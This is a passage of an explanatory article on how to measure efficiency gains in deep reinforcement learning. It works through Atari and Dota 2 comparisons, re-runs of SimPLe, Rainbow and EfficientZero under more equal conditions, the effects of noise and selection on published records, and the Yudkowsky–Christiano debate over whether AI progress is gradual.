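Sources give different figures for the elapsed time. OpenAI's web summary of Hernandez and Brown's study says three months, while the study itself says two. Berner and colleagues also write that Rerun took two months, but their dates for it, May 18 to June 12, are 25 days apart. Two months is the time from the championship match to the end of Rerun.

### Atari: Agent57 and MEME

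The largest gain is in data efficiency, not compute efficiency. MEME, an improved version of Agent57 built by Kapturowski and colleagues, outscored the human tester on all 57 Atari games with 200 times fewer frames than Agent57, which Badia and colleagues had presented 30 months earlier. Data efficiency therefore doubled every 3.9 months on average.

Agent57 learns 32 policies that differ in how much they explore and how far ahead they look. It trains each policy only on experience that policy collected, whereas MEME trains all 32 on every transition. Agent57 also calculates its training targets with an older copy of the network, which makes training more stable but delays learning from rare rewards. MEME uses the current network instead, and keeps training stable by skipping some updates that would move its estimates too far from those of an older copy. Removing both the current-network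 targets and the skipping of updates hurt MEME's performance more than removing any other component.

The 200-fold figure depends on the slowest games, because an agent meets the target only when it has outscored the tester on all 57. For the median game, the reduction was 35-fold, which gives a doubling time of 5.8 months. Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight games, including Skiing, where the reduction was largest.

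The gain also doesn't extend to every score. MEME's median human-normalized score was 1,185 percent after 1 billion frames, while Agent57's was 1,933 percent after 90 billion. MEME's run never reached Agent57's final median, so it shows no reduction in the frames needed to reach that score.

MEME probably reduced computation by less than it reduced experience, because its network is deeper and it reuses transitions more often. Similarly, in the ImageNet results, GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per pass, so its total operations fell only by a factor of 4.3.

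### Fewer operations or faster training

Training time can fall without any reduction in operations. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) introduced BTR, an agent that can be trained on a desktop computer. BTR adds six existing improvements to Rainbow and trains on 200 million frames in under 12 hours, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow. Its interquartile mean score on 60 games is 7.4, compared with 1.9 for Rainbow.

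These figures compare the two agents after the same number of frames, not at the same score. BTR probably passes Rainbow's final score well before its run ends, so the hours needed to reach that score should have fallen by a factor of more than 35/12, or about 2.9.

Much of the speedup comes from doing more work in parallel. Rainbow takes four steps in one copy of the game and then makes an update with 32 transitions. BTR plays 64 copies at once, takes one step in each, and makes an update with 256 transitions, so it uses each transition four times on average instead of eight. But its network is larger, so the total number of operations may not have fallen.

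BTR was published in 2024, but the component that contributed most to its performance, a network design called Impala, dates from 2018. On a set of five games, Rainbow with this network scores 6.3, and the complete BTR scores 7.7.

Hardware and software have improved as well. In 2015, DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. Clark and colleagues report that Rainbow took only 35 hours for the same number of frames. Better algorithms cannot explain this difference, because Rainbow does more calculation per update than DQN.

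Training that finishes sooner can even require more operations. In early tests for Dota 2, Berner and colleagues found that batches eight times larger cut the updates needed to reach a given skill level by a factor of about 2.5. With enough extra chips, training would finish about 2.5 times faster but use about 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times as much experience and computation.

The simulator also affects how much computation training takes. The Dota 2 team ran each game at about half its normal speed so that it could run slightly more than twice as many in parallel. It also gave the agent lists of numbers instead of screen images, since drawing the images would have multiplied the computation required. Choices like these reduce the computation per hour of play without reducing the number of hours an agent needs.

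### Turning one gain into a yearly rate

The table converts each gain into a doubling time and into the yearly gain that would follow if the same pace continued.

| Comparison | Later result | Measured in | Gain | Months | Doubling time, months | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to EfficientNet | May 2019 | operations | 44 | 84 | 16 | 1.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | Dec 2018 | operations | 8 | about 12 | 4 | 8 |
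| ELF OpenGo to KataGo | Feb 2019 | GPU time | 50 | 14* | 2.5 | 29 |
| OpenAI Five to Rerun | June 2019 | operations | 5 | 2 to 3 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 625 to 15,625 |
| Agent57 to MEME, all games | Sept 2022 | frames | 200 | 30 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Agent57 to MEME, median game | Sept 2022 | frames | 35 | 30 | 5.8 | 4 |
| Rainbow to BTR | Nov 2024 | hours | over 2.9 | 85 | under 55 | over 1.2 |

*This doubling time is counted from the first AlphaZero paper, whose method ELF replicated. Counting from ELF's own paper, which is also from 2019, would make it much shorter.

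The Dota 2 figures are the most extreme. A fivefold gain every three months compounds to 5⁴ = 625 in a year, and one every two months compounds to 5⁶ = 15,625. Even at the slower rate, the computation needed to match Rerun would fall from 150 petaflop/s-days to 0.0004 within two years, less than a tenth of the 0.0054 that *AI and compute* calculates for AlexNet in 2012. A program could not plausibly learn to beat the Dota 2 world champions with so little computation.

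The ImageNet records show that a doubling time estimated from two results is unreliable, even when the long-term trend is fairly steady. In OpenAI's dated list, the record rose from 11 to 21 times AlexNet's efficiency between April and July 2017, which gives a doubling time of less than 3 months. Over the next year, it rose only from 21 to 25 times, which gives almost 4 years. The doubling time for the whole series is 16 months.

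Reinforcement learning comparisons are also likely to cover a period of unusually fast progress. The first system to achieve something new often uses a lot of compute, because its designers are trying to make it work at all. OpenAI compares this to chip development, where a new design comes first and refinements then make it cheaper. Comparing the first system with its first refinement therefore captures the easiest savings. Hernandez and Brown warn that their Go and Dota 2 results cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group, so they should not be interpreted in the same way as the image recognition trend.

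Selection in what gets published makes the problem worse. Wu and Kapturowski and colleagues presented their efficiency gains as main results, and a researcher who matched an old system without such a gain would have had little to publish. Hernandez and Brown cite a similar warning from Katja Grace, who studied progress in six areas of computing. Grace considered her own estimates optimistic, partly because areas with fast progress attract more attention.

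These comparisons miss one important kind of progress because they begin only once a system has succeeded. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed over 1,000 times as much computation as AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, to reach the same level at Go. The table omits such gains because nobody would pay to train the inefficient version. Total progress may therefore be larger than the table shows, even though the short-term rates are too high to extrapolate.

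Hernandez and Brown use the short comparisons more cautiously, to estimate how much further progress would be needed to match image recognition over a longer period. After the eightfold gain in Go, another threefold gain over five years would be enough to exceed the image recognition rate. KataGo probably achieved that threefold gain, although Wu compared it with ELF, not AlphaZero. Dota 2 would need another fivefold gain over five years. With no further gain in that time, its doubling time would rise from about one month to more than two years.

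## Controlled re-runs: how much was new method, tuning or noise

Several research groups have re-run old and new algorithms under more equal conditions to find out how much of a published gain came from a new method, tuning or luck. On Atari 100k, such re-runs showed that much of the first big advance came from tuning, and they changed the ranking of some later agents.

### SimPLe against a retuned Rainbow

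SimPLe, the 2019 agent that practises inside a world model, looked like a large advance. Kaiser and colleagues reported that it learned faster than a highly tuned Rainbow on almost all of the 26 games. In Freeway, it needed less than a tenth of the samples Rainbow did. In each of 15 rounds, SimPLe trains the model to predict the next image and reward, practises in the model for at least 800,000 steps, and plays 6,400 steps of the real game.

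Rainbow's tuning did not suit this comparison. Kaiser and colleagues chose the settings by Rainbow's average score on one game, Pong, after 1 million steps, ten times the budget they used to compare the agents. For all five settings they searched, they ended up with the values Rainbow had used in 2017 for runs of 50 million steps. The agent therefore spent the first 20,000 of its 100,000 steps only collecting experience, then made one update every four steps, or about 20,000 updates in all.

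Three months later, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) questioned whether SimPLe's gain came from the world model. When an agent uses a model to predict what follows a situation it has already met, the model can at best return what the replay buffer already holds. Practising in the model should then be no better than replaying stored experience more often. SimPLe's simulated games continue for about 50 steps from a stored situation, so the argument does not strictly cover them, and only an experiment could show whether it holds there.

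Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow update after every step and start learning after 1,600 steps. They also had it add up 20 steps of real rewards, instead of 3, before relying on its own estimate of the rest, and they used a smaller network and a higher learning rate. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was about 25 percent ahead after 100,000. They report that it beat SimPLe on 17 of 26 games, though the scores in their table give 16. Rainbow learned from 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated ones.

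More frequent updates helped most. Returning to one update every four steps hurt more than shortening the sum of rewards. Updating every four steps with four times as many transitions per update gave the same total amount of replay, but the agent still did significantly worse.

In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) went further and gave Rainbow eight updates per step, 32 times the usual number. After 100,000 steps, this "overtrained" Rainbow had a median human-normalized score of 20.4 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for SimPLe and 2.3 percent for the Rainbow from the SimPLe paper. In Freeway, where SimPLe's advantage had been largest, the overtrained Rainbow scored 25 points and SimPLe 16.7.

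Kaiser and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the results were on a par, with each retuned Rainbow ahead on 13 games and SimPLe on the other 13. They pointed out that van Hasselt and colleagues had compared Rainbow with an early version of SimPLe, which Kaiser's team had since improved. The per-game scores support this reply, but the improved version trains its world model for longer, so extra computation helped SimPLe too. Later researchers mostly sided with the critics. For example, *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced a stronger agent called SPR, describes the retuned Rainbows as comparable or superior to SimPLe while using far less computation.

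### The size and date of the tuning gain

The size of the gain depends on which earlier version of Rainbow is the baseline. The table gives median human-normalized scores on the 26 games, calculated from the per-game results of Kielak and of Kaiser and colleagues.

| Agent | Updates per step | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, 2017 settings, as Kielak ran it | 0.25 | 0% | 3% | about 14% | about 70% |
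| Rainbow from the SimPLe paper | 0.25 | 2% | 56% | 84% | – |
| Overtrained Rainbow | 8 | 20% | 33% | – | – |

In Kielak's own runs, the standard Rainbow needed between 1 and 2 million steps to reach the score that the overtrained one reached in 100,000, a 10- to 20-fold gain in sample efficiency without a new idea. Compared with the Rainbow from the SimPLe paper, the gain is less than fivefold, because that agent was already at 56 percent after 500,000 steps. The two standard Rainbows used the same public code library and nominally the same main settings, so some other difference, perhaps in exploration or evaluation, must explain the large gap between them.

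Tuning raised Rainbow's sample efficiency at least tenfold but did not reduce computation. The overtrained Rainbow made about 640,000 updates in its 100,000 steps, which is 1.3 to 2.6 times the 245,000 to 495,000 updates that Kielak's standard Rainbow had made by the time it reached the same median.

The retuned agents, however, took much less time to train than SimPLe. Kielak reports that the overtrained Rainbow finished within 24 hours on eight processor cores, whereas SimPLe took more than three weeks. SimPLe's world model takes about 32 milliseconds on a GPU to simulate one step, compared with about 0.4 milliseconds for a step of the real game. Simulating 15.2 million steps therefore takes more than five days.

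Kielak found a similar pattern with more data. Episodic Backward Update, a 2019 method that replays whole episodes from end to start, beat standard DQN on 20 of 25 games after 10 million frames, but on only 14 when DQN made four times as many updates. The extra updates made DQN worse on nine games.

The re-runs also make it hard to date the progress. The retuned Rainbow appeared in June 2019, but the algorithm dates from October 2017, and anyone could have changed its settings then. A tenfold gain between those dates implies a doubling time of six months. Crediting the whole gain to 2017 instead implies a larger jump that year and no progress for the next 20 months.

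A forecast of published records should use the later date, because a record changes only when someone publishes a better result. But gains from tuning are a poor basis for extrapolation, because adjusting a setting brings little once it is close to its best value, and nobody knows in advance how many old algorithms still have badly chosen settings.

### A hundred runs per game

Unlike a gain from tuning, a gain from luck won't reliably recur when an agent is retrained. To measure how much luck affects Atari 100k scores, Agarwal and colleagues re-ran five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. Two were the retuned versions of Rainbow, called DER (van Hasselt and colleagues' version) and OTR (Kielak's). The other three, DrQ, CURL and SPR, add ways of learning more from each image. DrQ trains on altered copies of the images, CURL learns to match altered copies of the same image, and SPR learns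 to predict its own internal description of future images. Including a variant of DrQ and some extra runs of DER, the study took 18,200 training runs and at least 2,400 days of GPU time.

Agarwal and colleagues then drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median score each time, as if each set had been a separate paper. The published medians were unreliable. OTR had a higher published score than DER, the other Rainbow variant, but the re-runs suggest that DER is better. With five runs per agent, the 95 percent confidence interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18, on a scale where human play is 1. It took 25 runs to detect a true improvement of 25 percent in the median, and 100 to detect one of 10 percent.

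Medians from few runs are also biased. SPR's expected median was about 0.03 higher with 5 runs than with 100, which is more than a third of its average lead over the DrQ variant. This happens because the median depends on which game is in the middle, and noise in each game's average can change which game that is. The bias differs in size and direction between agents, so it does not cancel out in a comparison.

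Some of the claimed gains came from differences in scoring. The CURL paper reported the best of ten evaluations during training, while others reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in CURL's way, it did far better than CURL's published result, although CURL had supposedly improved on DER. The SUNRISE paper reported its agent's results with the best of eight settings, chosen separately for each game. Doing the same for DER, with a dummy setting that changed nothing, reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent lead.

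The problem extends beyond Atari 100k. On the full Atari suite, C51's scores overlap substantially with those of DQN trained with a newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights). This matters for Dorner's series, in which C51 ends the standstill of 2016. On six DeepMind Control tasks, most agents did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, several methods reported as improvements had only a 50 to 70 percent chance of beating the older method on a randomly chosen game.

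But progress can be real even when confidence intervals are wide. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed the lead. Noise can change the order of agents with similar scores, but the long-term gain is too large for noise to explain. DER's per-game scores give a median of 0.16, and BBF reached a median of 0.92 four years later.

### Newer agents and the same noise

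Newer algorithms still give noisy results. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and Soft Actor-Critic 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In about two thirds of cases, the scores differed significantly from a bell curve. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30 percent of PPO runs failed, and their scores fell outside the usual range of one standard deviation around the mean.

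Tanaka and Mahmood also compared four algorithms on DeepMind Control. TD-MPC, a world-model agent from 2022, was the most data-efficient, ahead of its 2024 successor, TD-MPC2. A newer version is therefore not always more data-efficient, perhaps because its designers had other aims. On five Atari games, Rainbow's scores were higher on average than DQN's but varied about as much between runs.

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists published Atari 100k scores for the world-model agent DreamerV3 beside reproduced ones. The reproduced scores were lower in Crazy Climber (47,130, compared with 86,225 published) and Bank Heist (146, compared with 398), but higher in Amidar (294, compared with 97). Replication was not the paper's main purpose, and differences in code or settings may explain some of the gaps. A new agent can look better or worse than DreamerV3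 on these games depending on which set of scores is used.

Single training runs are also unreliable evidence in reinforcement learning on pretrained models. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate computer interfaces, retracts one of its earlier claims. In a single training run, the agent had made a particular click in none of 14 trials. Across five repeated runs, the rate ranged from 0 to 86 percent. The paper estimates that, with this much variation, a single-run comparison of a typical published improvement is little better than chance at showing whether the method helps or hurts.

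### Why the best of several noisy results is too high

The more results a record is chosen from, the more luck it is likely to contain. Suppose several teams publish agents with the same true sample efficiency, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a typical result is wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The errors average zero, but the record is the result with the largest error, which is usually positive. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected overstatement is as follows:

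| Number of results | Expected largest error, in standard deviations | Overstatement of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2-fold |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5-fold |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7-fold |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.9-fold |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.2-fold |

For ten results, for example, the overstatement is a factor of 2^(0.5 × 1.54), or about 1.7. The record keeps rising as more papers appear, even if no method improves. Twenty such papers over five years would produce an apparent doubling time of about 64 months. This is much longer than the 10 to 18 months that Dorner estimated for Atari, so selection alone could not have produced that trend.

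Selection has a larger effect on a forecast for a single year. Suppose true efficiency doubles every 13 months, or grows 1.9-fold per year, and the current record is 1.7 times too high. An agent published a year from now with 1.9 times the record-holder's true efficiency, measured without error, would beat the record by only about 11 percent, and progress would seem to have almost stopped. A forecaster who multiplied the lucky record by 1.9 would overestimate the next record by a factor of 1.7.

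Kaiser and colleagues trained SimPLe five times per game and published both the average and the best run. On the scale used for DER above, the median across the 26 games is 13 percent using the average scores and 26 percent using the best run for each game. Kaiser and colleagues took the high scores as a sign of SimPLe's further potential, but part of the difference comes from choosing the best of five runs.

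Agarwal and colleagues reject the defence of this choice that an engineer could also train several agents and keep the best. They argue that doing so is a different algorithm, which needs several runs of its own to evaluate. It would also use five times as much experience, 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, and so give up much of the sample efficiency that the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Rankings at small and large budgets

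Even a reliable ranking may hold only for the amount of data at which researchers measured it. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that researchers working on Atari 100k have long ignored this. They compared new agents with Rainbow and other algorithms that did best after 200 million frames, and assumed these would also be the strongest baselines after 400,000.

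Korkmaz trained seven algorithms from the DQN family on both budgets. After 100,000 steps, Dueling DQN had the best median. This 2015 algorithm separately estimates how good a situation is and how each action compares with the others.

| Algorithm | Median after 100,000 steps | Mean after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% |
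| Prioritized replay | 8.4% | 27.9% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% |
| DQN | 4.8% | 15.4% |

The distributional methods (C51, QR-DQN and IQN) do best on the full budget, but they have more to learn and so need more data early in training.

A theorem in the paper makes this trade-off precise for a simpler kind of learner, which estimates Q-values as a weighted sum of d features. Its regret is the reward it loses over K episodes compared with perfect play. Leaving out constants and the length of an episode, the regret grows like

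d√K + √d · I · K,

where I is the error that remains however much data the learner has. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of having too simple a model. Take a small model with d = 10 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001. After 10,000 episodes, the small model's regret is about 4,200 and the large one's about 10,100. After a million episodes, the figures are about 326,000 and 110,000, so the order has reversed.

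The theorem shows only that such a reversal can happen. It concerns constructed worst cases and linear models, while Atari agents use deep networks. The experiments are more relevant, and they cast doubt on some published gains. DrQ's originally reported median was 82 percent above DER's. But DrQ builds on Dueling DQN, and that median is only 11 percent above the one Korkmaz measured for Dueling DQN alone. Korkmaz's Dueling DQN median is also 15 percent above the DrQ median from Agarwal and colleagues' re-run.

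For the small budget, however, Korkmaz gave all seven algorithms the settings from the DrQ paper. DrQ's designers chose those settings for an agent based on Dueling DQN, so they may suit Dueling DQN better than the other algorithms. The retuned Rainbow showed how much an algorithm can gain from its own settings. Dueling DQN's lead also depends on using the median, since Double DQN and C51 have higher means.

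Other results also suggest that the order changes with more training, though less completely. The overtrained Rainbow was far ahead of the SimPLe paper's Rainbow after 100,000 steps but well behind it after 500,000. SimPLe lost its advantage over PPO by 500,000 steps. But *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested a method designed for 100,000 steps and found it ahead of a Rainbow baseline on four of five games, both at that budget and after 1.5 million steps, although the order changed in two of the games.

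The budgets also differ in which games they include. Kaiser and colleagues selected the 26 games of Atari 100k because SimPLe or Rainbow scored better than random play on them after 100,000 steps. Korkmaz criticizes this as selection bias, since it leaves out games on which other algorithms might have done well. For both reasons, a doubling time fitted to Atari 100k records does not apply to the full suite, and a single trend fitted to both series would mix progress with the effect of changing the test.

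## EfficientZero: one paper's jump and the dispute over it

In the autumn of 2021, *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which nearly tripled the best median score on Atari 100k. The previous record was SPR's 41.5 percent. EfficientZero was the first agent to outscore the human tester on both the mean and the median after about two hours of play per game. Within days, AI researchers were arguing about whether the result disproved the idea that AI progress is gradual. The answer depended on how many samples EfficientZero had saved, which nobody had measured.

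### How MuZero plans

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero plans with the rules of the game, which its programmers supply. MuZero gets no rules and has to learn a model of the game from experience. It uses three connected networks:

- The representation network turns recent screen images into a state, an internal description made of numbers.
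- The dynamics network takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The prediction network takes a state and outputs a policy and a value, an estimate of the discounted future reward from that state.

MuZero's states only have to contain what helps to predict rewards, values and good actions. Unlike SimPLe, MuZero does not predict the images themselves.

Before each move, the agent uses these networks to search a tree of possible futures. EfficientZero runs 50 simulations per move. Each one starts at the current state and follows promising actions until it reaches one that the search has not tried. The networks then predict what that action leads to, and the search adds the result to the average for every action along the path. At each state on the way, the search picks the action with the highest value of

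Q + 1.25 · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result for the action so far, P is the probability the policy gives it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all actions in that state. (The factor 1.25 rises very slightly with N.) Suppose the search has tried one action 13 times with an average of 0.5 and another 3 times with an average of 0.4, and P is 0.5 for both. The formula gives 0.68 for the first and 1.03 for the second, so the search looks again at the less explored action.

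The shares of tries that actions receive during the search usually form a better policy than the network's own. The agent therefore acts on these shares and trains the network to reproduce them. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also repeats the search on stored situations with the latest network, which produces new training targets from old experience.

EfficientZero builds on MuZero Reanalyze, which was not designed for very small budgets. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero Reanalyze reached a mean score of 2,169 percent on Atari after 200 million frames. Ye and colleagues ran their own version of it on Atari 100k and got a mean of 56 percent and a median of 23 percent, both below SPR's.

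SPR trains a retuned Rainbow to also predict its own future states, and it does no planning. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* reported a median score 55 percent above the previous best.

### Three additions

MuZero's dynamics network learns only from errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies. These errors provide little information per step, especially in games where most rewards are zero. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss. After the agent acts, the representation network turns the next real image into a state, and training pulls the dynamics network's predicted state towards it. A state consists of 2,304 numbers, so the dynamics network gets much more feedback from each step. Training applies this loss to predictions up to five steps ahead.

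SPR uses almost the same loss, but only to improve its internal description of the images. EfficientZero also plans with the predicted states, so errors in them do more harm. To see what the loss changed, Ye and colleagues trained a separate network to turn states back into images. Without the consistency loss, this network could recover the basic picture only from the current state, but with the loss it could also do so from predicted states.

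The next change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong, a player who does not move will clearly miss the ball, but the exact step at which the point will be lost is hard to predict. MuZero has to predict the reward at each step, although its search only needs the sum of rewards along a path. EfficientZero predicts this sum directly, using a network with memory. On a fixed set of Pong data, predicting each reward gave lower training error, but predicting the sum gave much lower error on new data.

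The last change corrects stale targets. MuZero's target for the value of a state adds up the next five rewards in the stored game and then the estimated value of the state that follows. If the game is old, those rewards came from a worse policy. EfficientZero uses fewer of them as the data age:

number of rewards = 5 − ⌊age / 30,000⌋, but at least 1,

where age is the number of training updates since the agent collected the data, and the brackets mean rounding down. For data that are 70,000 updates old, it uses three rewards. It then runs a new search from the state after the last of them to estimate the remaining value. In Up N Down, the correction reduced the average error in the value targets from 0.66 to 0.57.

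Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to test how much each contributed. The table uses the scores from the conference version of their paper.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 190.4% | 116.0% |
| Without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the summed rewards | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the correction of stale targets | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 56.2% | 22.7% |
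| SPR | 70.4% | 41.5% |

Each removal takes the median below human level. Removing the consistency loss lowers it most, to below SPR's median. *EfficientZero*, an explanatory essay, therefore sums up the agent as "MuZero plus SPR". It describes the large benefit of the consistency loss as hard to explain, since predicting states in detail could also waste the network's capacity on things that do not matter for the game.

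The contributions are less independent than they appear in the table. If they were fully independent, the factors by which the score falls when each component is removed would multiply to the total gain over MuZero. Their product is close to the total gain for the mean (3.6 versus 3.4) but not for the median (almost 10 versus 5.1).

Noise also makes the table's ranking of the changes less precise. In a second set of tests on eight games, the full EfficientZero scored 6,219 points in Asterix. In the three runs behind the revised results, it scored between 15,031 and 43,220. These gaps between runs of the same agent are larger than many of the gaps between versions.

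### The scores and the computing time

In a revised version of the conference paper, with three training runs per game, Ye and colleagues report a mean of 194.3 percent, up from 190.4, and a median of 109.0 percent, down from 116.0. With 26 games, the median is the average of the two middle scores, here those for Qbert and Pong. The revised paper contains two different averages for Qbert, and the higher one would give a median of about 111.5 percent. This probably explains why Schwarzer and colleagues later listed EfficientZero's median as 111.6 percent.

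The next game below these two is Freeway, at 74 percent. If EfficientZero had scored as low on Qbert as SPR did, its median would have been about 95 percent, and only the mean would have supported the headline claim of superhuman play. The mean depends heavily on one game, Breakout, which accounts for more than a quarter of it.

EfficientZero outscored the human tester on 14 of the 26 games and SPR on 17. On some of the other games, it scored far below SPR. In Kangaroo, for example, SPR beat the tester, while EfficientZero's human-normalized score was 23 percent.

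Comparing EfficientZero with DQN gives a much larger figure. On the same 26 games, DQN had a mean of 220 percent and a median of 96 percent after 200 million frames, and EfficientZero surpassed that median with a five-hundredth of the data. A 500-fold gain from February 2015 to November 2021 is a doubling time of 9 months. But this covers almost seven years of work by many groups and does not show how much EfficientZero itself contributed.

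Training EfficientZero took 7 hours on 4 GPUs per game, or 28 GPU-hours, so one run on all 26 games would take a single GPU about a month. MuZero used 64 TPUs for 12 hours per game, but it trained on much more experience and reached much higher scores, so comparing the two figures does not measure a gain in compute efficiency.

EfficientZero uses more computation to learn from less experience. It makes 120,000 updates with 256 transitions each, so it uses an average transition about 300 times, compared with 8 times in DQN. It also runs a new search for 99 percent of the sampled transitions to get a fresh policy target. These searches total more than 1.5 billion simulations per game, while choosing the 100,000 moves it plays takes 5 million.

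### Converting the jump into samples

The paper compares scores at a fixed budget. Measuring the gain in samples would require training SPR or MuZero Reanalyze until it matched EfficientZero and counting the steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emailed the paper's first author to ask for this number, who replied that the team had not measured it because long runs were too expensive.

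EfficientZero trained on 100,000 steps of Atari, or 400,000 frames, while MuZero trained on 200 million frames, a ratio of 500. Yudkowsky described EfficientZero's budget as 100,000 frames, which suggests a ratio of 2,000. Even the ratio of 500 is a poor guide to how many frames MuZero needed to match EfficientZero, because MuZero reached far higher scores with its 200 million.

The writer Gwern Branwen made a rough estimate from the paper's chart of mean scores, where MuZero Reanalyze was at about 50 percent and EfficientZero at about 190 percent. If scores rise in proportion to experience, MuZero would need 190 / 50 = 3.8 times as many samples to match EfficientZero. Gwern gave this as 760,000 frames compared with 200,000, but the correct figures are 380,000 steps compared with 100,000, or 1.52 million frames compared with 400,000. The error doesn't affect the factor of 3.8.

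The factor does depend on the choice of baseline and average. With the exact scores from the conference paper and the same assumption of straight learning curves, it ranges from 2.7 to 5.1:

| Baseline | From mean scores | From median scores |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero Reanalyze | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| SPR | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The assumption that learning curves are straight matters more. If scores grow in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power p, a score ratio of R corresponds to a sample ratio of R^(1/p). Gwern assumes p = 1, which gives a sample ratio of 3.8. With p = 0.5, where doubling the score takes four times the experience, the sample ratio is 14.

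Agents tuned for small budgets can improve very slowly with more samples. In Kielak's experiments, the overtrained Rainbow's median rose only from 20 to 33 percent between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, a p of about 0.3. If SPR, also a retuned Rainbow, improved just as slowly, it would need about 27 times as many samples to match EfficientZero's median. It might also never reach that median. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, said in the discussion that Atari agents often stop improving instead of progressing steadily, which makes any such ratio noisy.

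The true factor could also be below 3.8. The median score of the SimPLe paper's Rainbow at first rose more than proportionally with experience, and MuZero Reanalyze's might do the same.

The missing measurement could have been made with fewer than 200 million frames. At EfficientZero's speed, training MuZero Reanalyze for a million steps would take about 280 GPU-hours per game. That is a lot of compute across 26 games, but it would have replaced a guess that could be off by a factor of several.

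### Measuring the jump in months of trend

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on how much progress was already expected. One measure is the number of months the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. The table gives this number for the shortest and longest of Dorner's doubling times for the full Atari suite.

| Gain in samples | At a 10-month doubling time | At an 18-month doubling time |
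|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 3.8 | 19 months | 35 months |
| 10 | 33 months | 60 months |
| 27 | 48 months | 86 months |

MuZero appeared 24 months before EfficientZero. Dorner's trend predicts a gain of between 2.5 and 5.3 over that time. Gwern's 3.8 is in the middle of this range, so by this measure there was no jump.

But MuZero Reanalyze is a questionable baseline because it did not hold the record on Atari 100k and nobody had published such a result in 2019. Ye and colleagues ran it in 2021 with EfficientZero's settings, which may not suit it. SPR held the record and was only 16 months old. The trend predicts a 1.9- to 3.0-fold gain over that period. The straight-line estimate for SPR, 2.7 or 2.8, is near the top of that range, and a flatter learning curve would put EfficientZero years ahead of the trend.

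Dorner said at the time that the improvement did not seem extremely far off the trend, but was "a bit more" than expected for that year. Dorner also noted that Atari 100k contains only easier games.

The benchmark's history allows a second comparison, but only of scores. SimPLe had a median of 14.4 percent in March 2019, SPR 41.5 percent in July 2020, and EfficientZero 116.0 percent in November 2021. Both intervals are 16 months long. The median rose 2.9-fold in the first and 2.8-fold in the second, so by that measure EfficientZero kept up the existing pace almost exactly. The mean rose 1.6-fold in the first and 2.7-fold in the second, which looks like a clear acceleration.

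Several papers, including those on the retuned Rainbows and DrQ, raised the record in smaller steps between SimPLe and SPR, whereas almost all of the gain between SPR and EfficientZero came from one paper.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on gradual progress

Yudkowsky raised EfficientZero in a long-running debate with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, about how AI will develop. Christiano expected it to improve fairly continuously and predictably, even as it becomes powerful enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky thought sudden large advances were much more likely. On November 3, 2021, he wrote that the new result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. He considered this type of agent central to progress towards general AI, and DeepMind had worked hard on it.

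Shah doubted that the result was so dramatic. Shah first read "170% and 180% better" than SPR as 1.7 and 1.8 times the score, but the correct factors are 2.7 and 2.8, which Shah found more impressive but still not crazy. Yudkowsky replied that ratios of scores were close to meaningless, and that they should ask how many times more samples or computation the previous best agent would need to match it. Christiano agreed that samples were the natural unit, but also wanted to know how fast the benchmark had been improving and how many people had worked on it.

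Christiano compared Gwern's estimate with a guess at earlier progress. Agents in the previous years might have brought a fourfold gain and then a twofold gain, followed by another fourfold gain from EfficientZero. The latest gain would not be unusual in such a series. Together, the three gains would make a 32-fold improvement in three years, a doubling time of about 7 months, which is faster than Dorner's estimates for the full suite.

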